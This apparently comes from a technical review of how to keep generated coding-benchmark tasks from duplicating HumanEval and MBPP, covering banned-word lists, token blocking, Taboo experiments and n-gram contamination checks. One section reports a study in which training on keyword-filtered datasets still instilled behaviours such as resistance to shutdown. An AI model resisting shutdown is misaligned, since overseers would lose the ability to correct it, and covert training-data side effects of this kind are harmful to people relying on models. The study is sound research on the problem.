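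Spiesberger and colleagues found a semantic duplicate of MBPP 297 in Dolmino. Its description contains "nested_list" and "flattened list", and its function is named flatten_nested_list, but a whole-word search for "flatten" or "nested list" matches none of these. The only match is in a code comment, so a filter using these keywords would miss the duplicate unless it searched the solution as well as the description.

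A substring search matches an entry anywhere in the text, including inside longer words. It finds "flatten" in all of these names, but it works badly for short entries. For example, "plan" would also match "plant" and "explanation".

Substring searches depend on exact spelling. *DOMAINEVAL* (2024), an automatically built coding benchmark, uses a list to exclude code that could damage the computer running the tests. The list has two entries for the same file-deletion command because programmers can write it with single or double quotation marks. *CodeBenchGen* (2024) applies a similar list to generated items and acknowledges that an external function may carry out a banned operation without containing the banned word.

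It is usually better to normalize the text and the entries before comparing them:

1. Split identifiers at underscores and wherever a capital follows a lower-case letter, so that flatten_list and flattenList both become two words.
2. Convert everything to lower case.
3. Reduce each word to its stem, so that "flattened" and "flattening" become "flatten".
4. Search for the entries as whole words or phrases.

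With these rules, the entry "flatten" matches the Dolmino description. Stemming can also create false matches. It turns "nested" into "nest", so a ban on "nested" would reject a task about birds' nests.

The builder should also test each entry on a sentence it is supposed to match. The examples from the list by Chen, Le and colleagues include "facilite", presumably a misspelling of "facilitate". A search for "facilite" would not find "facilitate", whether it matches whole words or substrings.

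### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of rejected items that are duplicates, and recall is the share of duplicates that the list rejects. Suppose the team tries two short lists against MBPP 297, one containing "flatten" and "nested" and the other containing "flatten" and "nested list", using the normalized matching above. The last three tasks in this table are made up for illustration.

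| Task | Duplicate of MBPP 297? | List with "nested" | List with "nested list" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure. | Yes | Rejected | Rejected |
| Some elements of a list may themselves be lists. Return every value in order, with no inner lists left. | Yes | Accepted | Accepted |
| Given the levels of the nested headings in a report, return their numbers, such as 1, 1.1 and 1.2. | No | Rejected | Accepted |
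| A car park is free for 20 minutes and then charges by the hour. Return the fee for a given stay. | No | Accepted | Accepted |

The first list rejects two tasks, one of which is a duplicate, so its precision is 1/2. It catches one of the two duplicates, so its recall is also 1/2. The second list has a precision of 1 and the same recall. Replacing a word with a phrase kept the task about headings without letting another duplicate through.

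The team could raise recall to 1 by adding "inner list", but this would only fit the list to a rewording they have already seen. A task about boxes that contain numbers and other boxes would still pass.

A realistic estimate of a banned-keyword list's recall needs many known duplicates. For their training experiments, Spiesberger and colleagues generated five rewordings of each MBPP question and tried to make them as different from one another as possible. A team building a list could do the same for a sample of its reference items, set half of the rewordings aside while writing the list, and measure recall on that half. To measure precision, the team would also have to label a sample of the generator's ordinary output by hand, because precision depends on how common duplicates are in that output.

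Suppose that 25 of the team's 500 tasks duplicate something in the reference set. A longer list rejects 15 of them, along with 45 good tasks, so its recall is 60% and its precision is 25%. Of the 440 tasks left, 10 are duplicates, so their share has fallen from 5% to 2.3%. The low precision can still do harm, even though the generator can easily replace the 45 good tasks, because those tasks have banned words in common and so probably have topics in common too.

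### Effects on coverage and difficulty

If the team bans "flatten", "palindrome", "prime" and "sort", it removes some of the standard exercises people use to learn Python. The remaining tasks may be new, but they no longer cover the same skills as HumanEval and MBPP. Automatic checks can also remove whole topics. In the benchmark by Chen, Le and colleagues, the generator never produced a passing description for 6 of the 42 teaching practices, so the benchmark has no questions about them. The checks also covered properties such as length, so the keyword list may not have caused all six omissions.

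Bans probably also make an evaluation harder. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data, so a list that bans familiar problems will tend to remove easy ones. A lower score on the new tasks than on MBPP would then be only weak evidence of contamination, as with LBPP.

Avoiding a standard term can also make a task harder to read. "Some elements of a list may themselves be lists" is less clear than "a nested list", and a model that misunderstands the sentence may fail even if it could write the program.

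To lose fewer new tasks, the team can automatically reject only those that contain a specific entry, such as an unusual function name or a distinctive phrase. A reviewer can compare tasks that contain a banned topic word with the reference set and keep the new ones. The team should also label tasks by topic before filtering and check how filtering changes the mix. If the share of tasks about lists falls from 30% to 10%, the team can ask the generator for more. This check doesn't work if the generator was told to avoid the banned words, because the missing tasks are never written. The team then needs to compare the topic mix with that of a batch generated without that instruction.

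## How well generators obey a list of banned words

A team can list the banned words in the generator's prompt, discard finished tasks that contain them, or block the words during generation. Each method can remove most of the listed words. There is much less evidence that removing them makes new tasks different from existing ones.

### Instructions, filters and token blocking

It takes almost no effort to add an instruction such as "Do not use 'flatten' or 'nested list'", and the generator can plan the whole task around it, for instance by choosing another topic. But the generator may not follow it. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models followed instructions more than 99% of the time when these matched what they would have done by default. The rate was 9.3 percentage points lower for instructions that went against their defaults. "Use X" also seemed easier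 to follow than "do not use Y". Both problems apply to a banned-keyword list, which prohibits words the generator tends to use.

A filter searches each finished task for banned words and discards any that match. It works with any generator, can search the solution as well as the description, and lets through only the banned words that its matching rules miss. The drawback is that discarded drafts have to be replaced. If a share q of drafts contains a banned word, each accepted task takes 1/(1 − q) drafts on average, which is about 1.1 when q is 10% and 3 when q is two thirds.

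Token blocking works during decoding, when software picks each new token from the model's probabilities. The simplest version sets the probability of certain tokens to zero. However, many words consist of several tokens. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, give the example of "catatonic", which a model may build from "cat" and "atonic". Blocking "cat" also blocks every other word that begins with that token.

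Paech and colleagues avoid this by backtracking. Their software lets the model write freely and looks for banned words or phrases after each token. When it finds one, it takes these steps:

1. Go back to the token that began the banned text.
2. Multiply the probability of that token by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1.
3. Pick again from the adjusted probabilities.

At s = 1 the ban is practically absolute. At s = 0.2 the factor is 1/100, so the model can still use a banned word if it has no plausible alternative, as with "tapestry" in an essay about tapestry weaving.

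Backtracking and simple token blocking were both tested on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, with lists of up to 8,000 phrases that language models overuse in fiction. Backtracking removed all the listed phrases without lowering writing quality, as rated by another model. Simple token blocking with the longest list lowered the rating from 68 to 28 out of 100.

Backtracking, however, cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 banned phrases and by 96% with 8,000, although a list for an evaluation would normally be much shorter. It also needs the token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Paech and colleagues avoided this slowdown by training the model not to use the phrases, which removed 83% to 92% of them with little loss of quality. But a team that revises its list after every batch would have to retrain the model each time.

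For programming tasks, the generator often writes the solution together with the description. If the team blocks "sort" and related forms in both, the generator can't call Python's sorted function and may write a longer, possibly incorrect solution. Blocking tokens only in the description is safer.

### Results from the game of Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a target word without using the forbidden words on a card, while others try to guess it. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) used 194 Italian cards to compare ways of enforcing a ban. It tested Gemma 3 4B, a smaller relative of the model above, and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that can reason at length before it answers. The models had to describe each target in at most 30 words.

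In one condition, the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words. In another, it listed them and ruled out words with the same root. The researchers also tried blocking tokens in advance and backtracking whenever a forbidden word appeared. The table shows the share of descriptions that followed the rules of the game.

| Model | Not told | Told | Tokens blocked in advance | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
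| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 34.0% | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |

Models used forbidden words much less often when they were told to avoid them, and also when they could reason first. Even with the instruction, gpt-oss-20b used a forbidden word in 16% of descriptions without reasoning, compared with 1% with reasoning.

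For gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, blocking looks worse than a simple instruction, mainly because descriptions containing the target word also counted as violations, although the prompt never told the models to avoid it. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b gave away the target in 3.1% of descriptions when told about the forbidden words and in 17.5% under either kind of blocking. Blocking almost eliminated the forbidden words, but the model often used another word it should have avoided. Similarly, a generator that can't write "flatten" might write "unnest" instead.

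Blocking in advance also removed many harmless words. It blocked an average of 469 tokens per card, out of a vocabulary of about 262,000. One card's list included the phrase "per la miseria". Because "per" and "la" are common Italian words, the software blocked 2,171 tokens for that card, including ordinary prepositions and articles.

A description can avoid every banned word and still be useless. Under blocking, Gemma described semolina as a small, often salty drop of liquid, and about 6% of the descriptions produced with blocking slipped into another language. People guessed the target from 38% of the descriptions produced with blocking and from 23% of those by models that had only been told about the ban. The guesses came from eight people and 80 cards, so the difference is uncertain. Even so, evaluation builders should check that tasks still make sense after enforcing a ban.

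Candussio and colleagues also tried to steer Gemma's internal activity away from the forbidden concepts, without naming the words in the prompt. Only 55.7% of these descriptions followed the rules, and 45% of those in the guessing test slipped into another language.

For most teams, it is probably enough to instruct the generator to avoid the banned words and then filter out drafts that contain them. If the generator avoids the words in nine drafts out of ten, the filter discards few drafts, and token blocking adds little.

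Taboo also shows why obeying a banned-word list isn't enough to keep items distinct. When people took time to write their descriptions, 97.5% followed the rules, and other people still guessed the target 85% of the time. A generator that describes an existing programming task this way, conveying the same idea without the banned words, has written a semantic duplicate.

### Why models write forbidden words

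Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, explains some of the failures by semantic pressure, the probability that a model would start its answer with the forbidden word if there were no ban. If the question is "What is the capital of France?", the pressure toward "Paris" is close to 1. The exact definition is

P₀ = Σ P(t(v) | context) · P(end | context, t(v)).

The sum runs over spellings v of the word, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", and t(v) is the token sequence for v. The second factor is the probability that the word ends after those tokens, so "Parisian" doesn't count.

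Rana wrote or collected 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, not to use that word. With 16 answers per prompt, the model used the forbidden word in 5% of answers when the pressure was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. The fitted curve is

violation rate = σ(−2.95 + 2.76P₀), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The curve gives about 5% at a pressure of 0, 17% at 0.5 and 45% at 1. Individual prompts vary widely around it, so pressure predicts the average better than it predicts any single case.

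Telling a model not to use "Paris" also puts that word in the prompt, where it can act as a cue. To test this, Rana compared the banned word's probability without the instruction (P₀) and with it (P₁). The instruction raised the probability in 27% of the prompts where the model's most likely answer broke the ban, and in 13% of those where it didn't. The effect was strongest in low-pressure prompts, where the model was unlikely to use the word anyway. In the 62 of these that failed, the instruction raised the probability by an average of 0.41.

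Most failures had a different cause. In 40% of them, the instruction lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to keep the model from using it, and in another 33% it had little effect. Rana traced the difference to the last few of the model's 28 layers. In failures, the parts of those layers that process each position separately pushed more strongly toward the forbidden word, and the attention mechanism, which brings in information from the rest of the prompt, pushed against it less.

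When Rana replaced the model's late-layer activity with activity from a run without the ban, the banned word became less likely in cases where the model had broken the ban and more likely in cases where it had obeyed. This is good evidence that the instruction itself can make the word more likely in some prompts and less likely in others.

The 44% figure probably overstates the problem for evaluation builders, because a generator can write about something else, while a model that can't answer "Paris" has few good alternatives. But a banned word can become more likely as the generator writes. "Flatten" is unlikely at the start of a new task, and much more likely once the generator has described turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. It may therefore be easier to influence the choice of topic than to ban the words that go with it. A request for a task about parking fees, for example, doesn't mention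 flattening.

Rana also suggests giving positive instructions or banning a whole category without naming the word, but didn't test either. These should help when naming the word prompts the model to use it, but they don't solve the more common problem of weak suppression.

### Related words that are not on the list

In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) describe running a companion chatbot called Lita for about a month with nine colleagues in Japan. Its prompt prohibited poetic language and named nine expressions to avoid. The ban covered Lita's messages but not the notes it kept about itself.

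The listed expressions appeared in about 1% of messages and 17.4% of notes. The style still wasn't ordinary, because sensory words that weren't on the list, such as words about sound, remained common. Lita used them about 5.4 times per 1,000 characters in its messages, compared with 2.5 for the human participants. Banning worked less well for punctuation. The prompt explicitly prohibited ellipses, but Lita still used them in 13% of its replies.

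Sensory words were about twice as common in the notes as in the messages, so the prohibition may have affected more than the listed expressions. The notes are an imperfect comparison, though, because their prompt asked Lita to record what it had noticed about itself, which may encourage poetic language.

The chatbot's development is also a reason to doubt that general instructions work better than lists. In the first version of the prompt, the developers only told Lita not to become "poem-like". They added the named expressions because its messages were still too poetic. This is one informal observation, but it suggests that a team should test a category-level instruction before replacing a list with it.

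A ban on "flatten" could leave related words such as "inner" unusually common in an evaluation. That isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a new task can use those words too.

### Keyword filters and side effects in training data

The most detailed study of keyword bans on generated data is about training data rather than evaluations. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for datasets that seem ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. For example, earlier researchers had found that training on outdated bird names can make a model answer as if it lived in the 19th century.

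Ye and colleagues chose eight behaviours, including resistance to being shut down and a preference for academic careers. For each, they wrote a list of 7 to 45 strings the data should not contain. The list for academic careers had eight entries, including "professor", "research" and "phd". The lists for two dangerous behaviours also banned related ordinary words, such as "car" and "road" for drunk driving.

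Four methods produced the datasets, most of which had 150 questions and answers. Three of the methods used a filter that matched whole words and ignored case. The team then trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on each dataset and checked whether it showed the behaviour more often than before.

| Method | How it used the list | Datasets produced | Datasets kept after all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data evolution, which revises dataset descriptions over many rounds | Told the writing models to avoid the strings, but removed nothing | 2,967 | 2,235 |
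| Dataset policy gradient, which trains a model to rewrite answers | Removed matching source examples and penalized matching rewrites | 2,048 | 882 |
| Phantom transfer, in which a model with the behaviour answers unrelated questions | Removed matching answers, then used another model to remove hints | 4,096 | 3,454 |
| Logit-linear selection, which picks examples from existing data | Removed matching examples | 8 | 4 |

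Of the 9,119 datasets, 6,575 (72%) still produced the behaviour by the study's criteria. The table doesn't show which use of the list worked best, because some of the methods searched for effective datasets. Phantom transfer didn't search for them, yet 84% of its datasets still had the side effect after passing a keyword filter and a check by another model.

The study's threshold for these numbers was low enough that training on ordinary data met it for some behaviours, so Ye and colleagues later added a stricter one. When they retrained the model on 540 datasets from an extended collection, 66% met the stricter threshold again. The effects were also often small. Every method used the lists, so the study doesn't show how much stronger the effects would have been without them.

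The result shows that text can lack every listed word and still pass on the behaviour those words describe, but it doesn't show how often keyword-free evaluation items are duplicates. Faint patterns spread across 150 answers can cause a side effect even when no answer mentions the behaviour. A duplicate has to contain the old task, so a careful reader has a better chance of finding it than of noticing those patterns.

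Phantom transfer also shows how much the share of answers rejected by filters can vary. The model wrote about 52,000 answers for each behaviour. For one behaviour, 49,049 short answers passed both filters. For another, only 251 longer answers did, even though the team had relaxed the second filter. A generator that keeps returning to a banned subject could also have most of its items rejected.

### The missing direct test

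Compliance rates measure how often a generator writes banned words, but an evaluation builder wants to know how often it repeats existing tasks. In the earlier example, 25 of the 500 tasks are duplicates. A banned-word list matches 60 of the tasks, including 15 of the duplicates. The table shows what might happen to these tasks under different kinds of enforcement.

| Enforcement | Tasks with banned words | Duplicates |
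|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 25 (5%) |
| Filter, with rejected tasks replaced | 0 | About 11 (2.3%) |
| Instruction, and the generator rewords the 60 tasks | 0 | 25 (5%) |
| Instruction, and the generator writes 60 new tasks instead | 0 | 10 (2%) |

Even if a generator perfectly obeys an instruction to avoid the banned words, the number of duplicates could therefore fall by more than half or not change. The effect of token blocking is just as uncertain, and the risk of rewording may be greater because backtracking starts only after the generator has begun to write about the banned subject. A filter doesn't encourage rewording, but it misses duplicates that never used a banned word.

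No published experiment seems to have generated evaluation items with and without a banned-keyword list and compared their overlap with existing data. The benchmark by Chen, Le and colleagues comes close, but its list targets unrealistic language and clues to the answer, and it has no comparison batch generated without the list. The paraphrasing experiment by Cegin and colleagues did compare prompts with and without taboo words, but it asked models to preserve the original meaning.

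A fairly simple direct test would give one generator the same request for short Python tasks under four conditions. It would have no banned-word list in the first, an instruction to avoid the listed words in the second, a filter that rejects tasks containing them in the third, and token blocking in the task descriptions in the fourth. Without knowing which condition produced each task, reviewers would compare it with the same reference set and judge whether an old solution also solved it. They would also check that the task was clear and its solution correct, because a method could seem to reduce duplication by producing fewer usable tasks. A fifth condition could assign topics without naming any banned words.

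The batches would have to be large. If a list reduced duplicates from 5% to 3%, the difference between two batches of 500 tasks would have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so chance could easily hide the effect. With 2,000 tasks per batch, the standard error would be about 0.6 points. Both figures are too low if the generator often repeats itself, because 20 versions of the same task provide less information than 20 different tasks.

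## Checking for copied text with n-gram overlap

A generated task may contain no banned word and still copy most of a sentence from an existing task. An n-gram check looks for runs of n consecutive words or tokens that two texts share. It doesn't require guessing in advance which words are suspicious, and it is fast enough for very large collections. It is the standard way to decontaminate training data.

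### How the check works

The details vary between tools, but the main steps are usually these:

1. Normalize the texts, for example by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation.
2. Split each text into tokens. Depending on the tool, a token is a word, part of a word or, in code, a single symbol.
3. List every run of n consecutive tokens. A text with m tokens has m − n + 1 runs, or none if m is smaller than n.
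4. Store the runs from one side in an index, a table that shows where each run occurs.
5. Look up the runs from the other side in the index.
6. Turn the matches into a score.
7. Flag the text if its score reaches a threshold.

The simplest score is the share of runs that match. If G(x) is the set of runs in text x, and R is the set of runs in the texts it is compared with,

overlap(x) = |G(x) ∩ R| / |G(x)|.

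The result is 1 if every run matches and 0 if none does. Under the strictest threshold, a single shared run is enough to flag a text.

The score depends on which text is x. If a new 100-word task includes the whole MBPP sentence about flattening a list, all of the sentence's runs match, but only a small share of the task's runs do. A builder looking for copied items should therefore calculate the score with the reference item as x, or calculate it both ways.

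Normalization can go further than removing capitals and punctuation. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes a training dataset, also drops common English words such as "a" and "to", so that the runs contain more of the content. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), which describes a model that proves theorems, replaces the name of each theorem when cleaning the training data, so a renamed copy still matches. An evaluation builder could do the same with function names.

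### What changes with n

The MBPP sentence "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure" has 10 words. Counting each word as a token, it has six 5-grams, three 8-grams and no 13-grams, so a check with n = 13 can't detect even an exact copy.

The table compares the MBPP sentence with six other texts. The middle columns give the share of its runs that also occur in each text.

| Text | Same task? | 8-grams | 5-grams | 3-grams | Longest shared run |
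|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Yes | 3/3 | 6/6 | 8/8 | 10 words |
| Write a function to unnest a given nested list structure. | Yes | 0/3 | 1/6 | 5/8 | 5 words |
| Write a Python program to flatten a given nested list structure. | Yes | 0/3 | 3/6 | 5/8 | 7 words |
| Given a nested list of integers, write a function that returns a flat list. | Yes | 0/3 | 0/6 | 1/8 | 3 words |
| Some elements of a list may themselves be lists. Return every value in order, with no inner lists left. | Yes | 0/3 | 0/6 | 0/8 | 1 word |
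| Write a function to convert a time to minutes. | No | 0/3 | 0/6 | 2/8 | 4 words |

Changing a single word can remove up to n matching n-grams. All three 8-grams in the MBPP sentence contain "flatten", so replacing it with "unnest" removes every 8-gram match. The third text, the w3resource exercise, shares a run of seven words with the MBPP sentence, so an 8-gram check misses it by one word. A 5-gram check finds both the reworded sentence and the exercise.

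A smaller n doesn't solve the problem for the fourth text. It shares only one three-word run with the MBPP sentence, "write a function". The unrelated task about time shares that run and one more, so any 3-gram threshold low enough to flag the reworded duplicate would also flag the unrelated task.

The same n can cover different lengths of text in different tools. If tokens are parts of words, an 8-gram is shorter than eight words. In code, a 13-gram may cover little more than one line. The line "for i in range(len(items)):" has 11 tokens if each bracket and the colon count separately.

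### Skipped tokens, common phrases and short items

Some checks extend a matching run while allowing a fixed number of mismatched tokens, called the skip budget. With a budget of 1, the version with "unnest" could match the whole MBPP sentence. But a skip budget usually covers only substitutions. The w3resource exercise has "Python program" in place of "function", and the extra word misaligns the beginnings of the two sentences.

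In the largest comparison of overlap measures, *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) found that raising the skip budget from 0 to 5 barely changed how benchmark items ranked by overlap. The rank correlations were all about 0.98 or higher.

Giving more weight to rare runs reduces false alarms from stock phrases. A common choice of weight is

w(g) = ln(N / d),

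where N is the number of reference items and d is the number that contain the run g. The score is then the total weight of the matching runs divided by the total weight of all runs in the item. In a set of 1,000 items, a run that occurs in 500 has a weight of 0.7 and a run that occurs in only one has a weight of 6.9. This would lower the score of the unrelated task in the table, because "write a function to" is a stock opening in MBPP. It would also lower the score of the reworded duplicate, whose only match is part of the same opening.

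A tool can also ignore common runs. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a list of allowed 13-grams that are common in Wikipedia and the training data. One example is "a i only b ii only c iii only d ii and iii", which comes from the answer options of multiple-choice tests. NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination*, the manual for a widely used tool, lists a separate limit, 10 by default, for n-grams that match many times. *MixtureVitae* filters out exam instructions and any run that occurs in a benchmark's own training questions.

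Items with fewer than n tokens need a separate rule. A tool can compare the whole text, which catches exact copies but also flags generic items, or it can set a minimum length. The daVinci-Prover developers automatically confirm a match with an ordinary-language problem only if the whole statement is identical and has at least 12 content tokens. MBPP 297 is shorter than that, so the rule would miss even an exact copy. Because many generated coding tasks are one sentence long, a builder should check which rule a tool uses before relying on its results.

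### Rules used by AI developers

In 2020, OpenAI treated a benchmark item as contaminated if it shared even one run of words with GPT-3's training data. The run length was 8 to 13 words, depending on the benchmark, and 13 became a common choice. Singh and colleagues describe quite different rules for later models. For PaLM, Google required more than 70% of an item's 8-grams to match. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched the training data for three randomly chosen 50-character strings from each item. For Llama 2, Meta allowed matching passages to differ by up to four tokens.

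Developers still have no common rule for n-gram checks. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), about a cybersecurity model, describes an 8-gram check that flags an item if more than half of its tokens match. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) describes how developers removed any model-written textbook that shared even one 13-gram with a benchmark.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a check using decon, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI. Decon splits each benchmark item into a question, an answer and sometimes a passage, then indexes runs of consecutive tokens. The team increased the run length for questions from the default of five tokens to eight. When the tool finds an indexed run in a training document, it extends the match token by token. Rare runs count for more,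 and short items have to match more closely than long ones. The team removed every document that scored at least 0.85.

They scanned their training data for text from 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results. So anyone who tests these models on one of the other benchmarks can't assume that the training data is free of that benchmark's text.

The main removal covered 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents. About 172,000 of these matches were nearly exact copies, scoring 0.95 or higher. Two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, accounted for 85% of the matches. MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, had only 137 matches in 24 documents, perhaps partly because its descriptions are short and have to match closely.

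Contamination was rare overall, but the second-highest rate was in a collection of synthetic texts about reasoning, planning and similar subjects, where about one in 6,000 documents contained a match. Near-exact benchmark questions can therefore end up in text written by a model. However, the model wrote many of these texts from questions and web pages supplied in the prompt, so it may have copied the benchmark questions from there instead of recalling them.

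The share of documents flagged is hard to compare across projects, even when they use the same tool. In an example from its manual, allenai's *Decon* flags 1,851 of about 5.2 million web documents, or 0.036%. *FLUX* (2026) used the same tool on another dataset and reports 243 flagged documents out of about 62 million, or 0.0004%. The first collection may contain more copies, but the two projects searched for different benchmarks and may have used different thresholds.

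The manual's example took about three and a half minutes for 30 GB of text. Comparing 500 new tasks with the 1,138 problems in HumanEval and MBPP takes almost no time, so a builder doesn't need to choose a large n to save time.

### False alarms

Short pieces of code often match by coincidence. Savenkov (2026), in *CIDR*, searched code from private company repositories for solutions to HumanEval and MBPP problems, including translations into other programming languages. He removed the 907 of 404,720 files (0.22%) that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a solution. Of these, 380 matched a single MBPP task, whose solution, translated into PHP, uses a generic way to divide a list into parts.

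Savenkov concluded that most of the 907 files merely contained common code. The files' origin supports this, since business software is unlikely to include benchmark solutions. He removed them anyway because he preferred losing some good files to missing a copy. He doesn't report checking all the files by hand, so the exact share of false alarms is unknown.

Short descriptions can cause the same problem. Chesnokov and Mingazov (2026), in *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise*, built a benchmark for finding code that answers Russian questions about 1C, a business software platform. They trained a search model on questions a language model had written about public code, then compared this training data with the benchmark.

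Their check flagged 8.85% of all benchmark items, but 22.83% of the 530 items from a catalog of code snippets. The 121 flagged items in the catalog break down as follows:

| What matched | Items | Share of the catalog |
|---|---|---|
| Only the code | 75 | 14.15% |
| Only the question | 35 | 6.60% |
| Both | 11 | 2.08% |

All 46 matching questions were generic titles of at most 12 words, such as "Copy an array". They counted as matches because the check compares any text under 13 tokens as a whole. Most of the code matches seem to be boilerplate that programmers repeat in many projects with little change. No question appeared in the training data together with its own benchmark code.

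Removing every flagged item from the benchmark changed the search model's main score only from 0.599 to 0.601, so the overlap doesn't seem to have helped it. A language model wrote the matching training questions. If it can produce the same short titles as a human catalog by coincidence, an exact match between two very short tasks is weak evidence that a generator recalled existing text. Such a match still matters to a builder who wants unfamiliar tasks, because "Copy an array" is the same exercise wherever the wording came from.

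Quoted passages are another source of harmless matches. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) attributes much of the overlap between one educational web corpus and three benchmarks to encyclopedia-style passages. A training document can contain such a passage without containing the benchmark's question or answer.

### Testing whether flagged items give an advantage

A check that flags half of a benchmark may have found widespread copying or just common phrases. Singh and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by examining whether models do better on the flagged items. They call their method ConTAM, short for Contamination Threshold Analysis Method, and it is based on the estimated performance gain:

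gain = score on the whole benchmark − score on the items that were not flagged.

To judge whether a gain could be due to chance, they divide it by σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the item scores on the whole benchmark and N is the number of unflagged items.

They applied this to 13 benchmarks and seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families, using four measures of overlap:

- The share of an item's runs that match.
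- The share of its tokens that belong to a matching run.
- The same share of tokens, but with each match extended as far as possible and mismatches allowed.
- The share of its tokens in the longest single match.

The last measure worked best. It showed a significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the others. On MBPP, only this measure showed a significant gain, and only for the four Llama models. A likely reason is that the other measures add up short matches from unrelated documents, so a collection of stock phrases can look like a copy.

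Singh and colleagues also compared n = 8, 10, 13 and 20, and found that values above 8 missed many items that seemed to give models an advantage. On PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, 67.9% of items had some overlap at n = 8 but only 33.8% at n = 10. They didn't test values below 8, so the results don't show whether decon's default of 5 would be better.

Ignoring runs that occurred only once in the training data also made the check miss useful matches. This is surprising because models are more likely to memorize text that occurs many times. One possible explanation is that a passage with a single exact match often has other copies that differ slightly.

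For the largest Llama model, the estimated gain was 18 percentage points on HumanEval. The best threshold for that benchmark flagged an item when a match covered only about a tenth of its tokens. Rules that require most of an item to match may therefore miss partial copies that help a model. However, two of the 13 benchmarks had up to about 50% of their items flagged without any significant gain.

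These estimates are probably somewhat too high. For each model and benchmark, Singh and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the clearest difference, which also favours differences that are large by chance. Flagged items may also be easier, and the method does not control for this, unlike that of Riddell and colleagues. The ranking of the measures is more convincing than the size of any single gain.

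Comparing the overall score with the score on unflagged tasks is of limited use when few items match. Suppose a check flags 20 of the team's 500 tasks, and a model solves all 20 but only 40% of the rest. The overall score is 42.4%, which is 2.4 points higher than the score on the unflagged tasks. That gain is about 1.1 standard errors, well below the usual cutoff of about 2. Such a small effect on the overall score doesn't show that the 20 tasks are new. Comparing the model's 100% on the flagged tasks directly with its 40% on the rest would show a clear difference.

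### Searching very large corpora

A team can easily compare its tasks with two benchmarks, but searching web-scale training data needs a different kind of index. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe one that takes up only 44% as much space as the text it covers. They indexed 46 terabytes of text, including the Pile, DCLM-baseline (a filtered web corpus) and several recent web crawls. Anyone can search this text on a website that counts exact matches for a short phrase in less than a second.

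One contamination check takes the 50-character string starting at each word of a benchmark question and counts how many of these strings occur in the corpus. A question is labeled dirty if at least 80% of its strings occur, suspicious if 20% to 80% do, and clean otherwise. A language model reviewed the dirty questions and labeled 1% to 3% of them false alarms, depending on the corpus. One false alarm was the benchmark question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also occurs in an unrelated dialogue.

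Small changes can affect the result because the search requires exact matches, including capital letters. The MBPP sentence has 58 characters and yields three strings. If a web page has the sentence with a lower-case "write", only two of the three match, and the question counts as suspicious instead of dirty. The w3resource exercise has no matching string because the longest stretch it shares with the MBPP sentence is 42 characters.

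In the Pile, this method found no dirty questions from HumanEval or MBPP, although Riddell and colleagues had found solutions to some of the problems there. Both results can be correct, because the Pile dates from 2020, before either benchmark existed. It can't contain copies of the published datasets but may still contain programs that match their short solutions. A team that searches only for its task descriptions would miss these matches.

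The results also depend on the date of the search. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* lists results for six web crawls from 2025. The share of dirty questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 0.7% in one crawl and 74.2% in the next. A few pages that reproduce the whole dataset could cause such a jump. For MBPP, the share stayed between 1.0% and 1.8%.

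The website also accepts new benchmarks for checking, but submitting private tasks to an outside service creates another way for them to leak.

### What a clean result shows

If none of the team's 500 tasks matches at n = 5, no task description repeats five consecutive words from HumanEval or MBPP, apart from any phrases the tool ignores. This rules out most careless copying, but not reworded duplicates such as the last two versions of the list-flattening task in the table. The K2-Horizon team acknowledges that its check can't find paraphrased or translated items. Because translation can hide copied text, the *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) team checked the English documents for its 36-language training dataset before translating them. A builder who generates tasks in several languages should also compare them in the language of the reference set.

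Papers sometimes overstate how clean their data is. *FLUX* calls its filtered training data "contamination-free", although the check covered nine benchmarks and looked only for exact or nearly exact copies. *Beyond Rephrasing* more carefully says that its 13-gram check finds only verbatim overlap, but it also calls its counts upper bounds on leakage. That can be true only for copied text, because the check doesn't count paraphrases. *Tmax* (2026) reports 0% overlap between its training tasks for computer agents and two benchmarks, based on 13-grams from the task descriptions, but a check with much shorter n-grams might have found some overlap.

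A score is more informative if the builder also reports these details:

- The value of n and what counts as a token.
- The reference set, with the date of any web search.
- Whether the check covered descriptions, solutions or both.
- The threshold and any list of ignored phrases.
- The number of items too short to contain a single n-gram.

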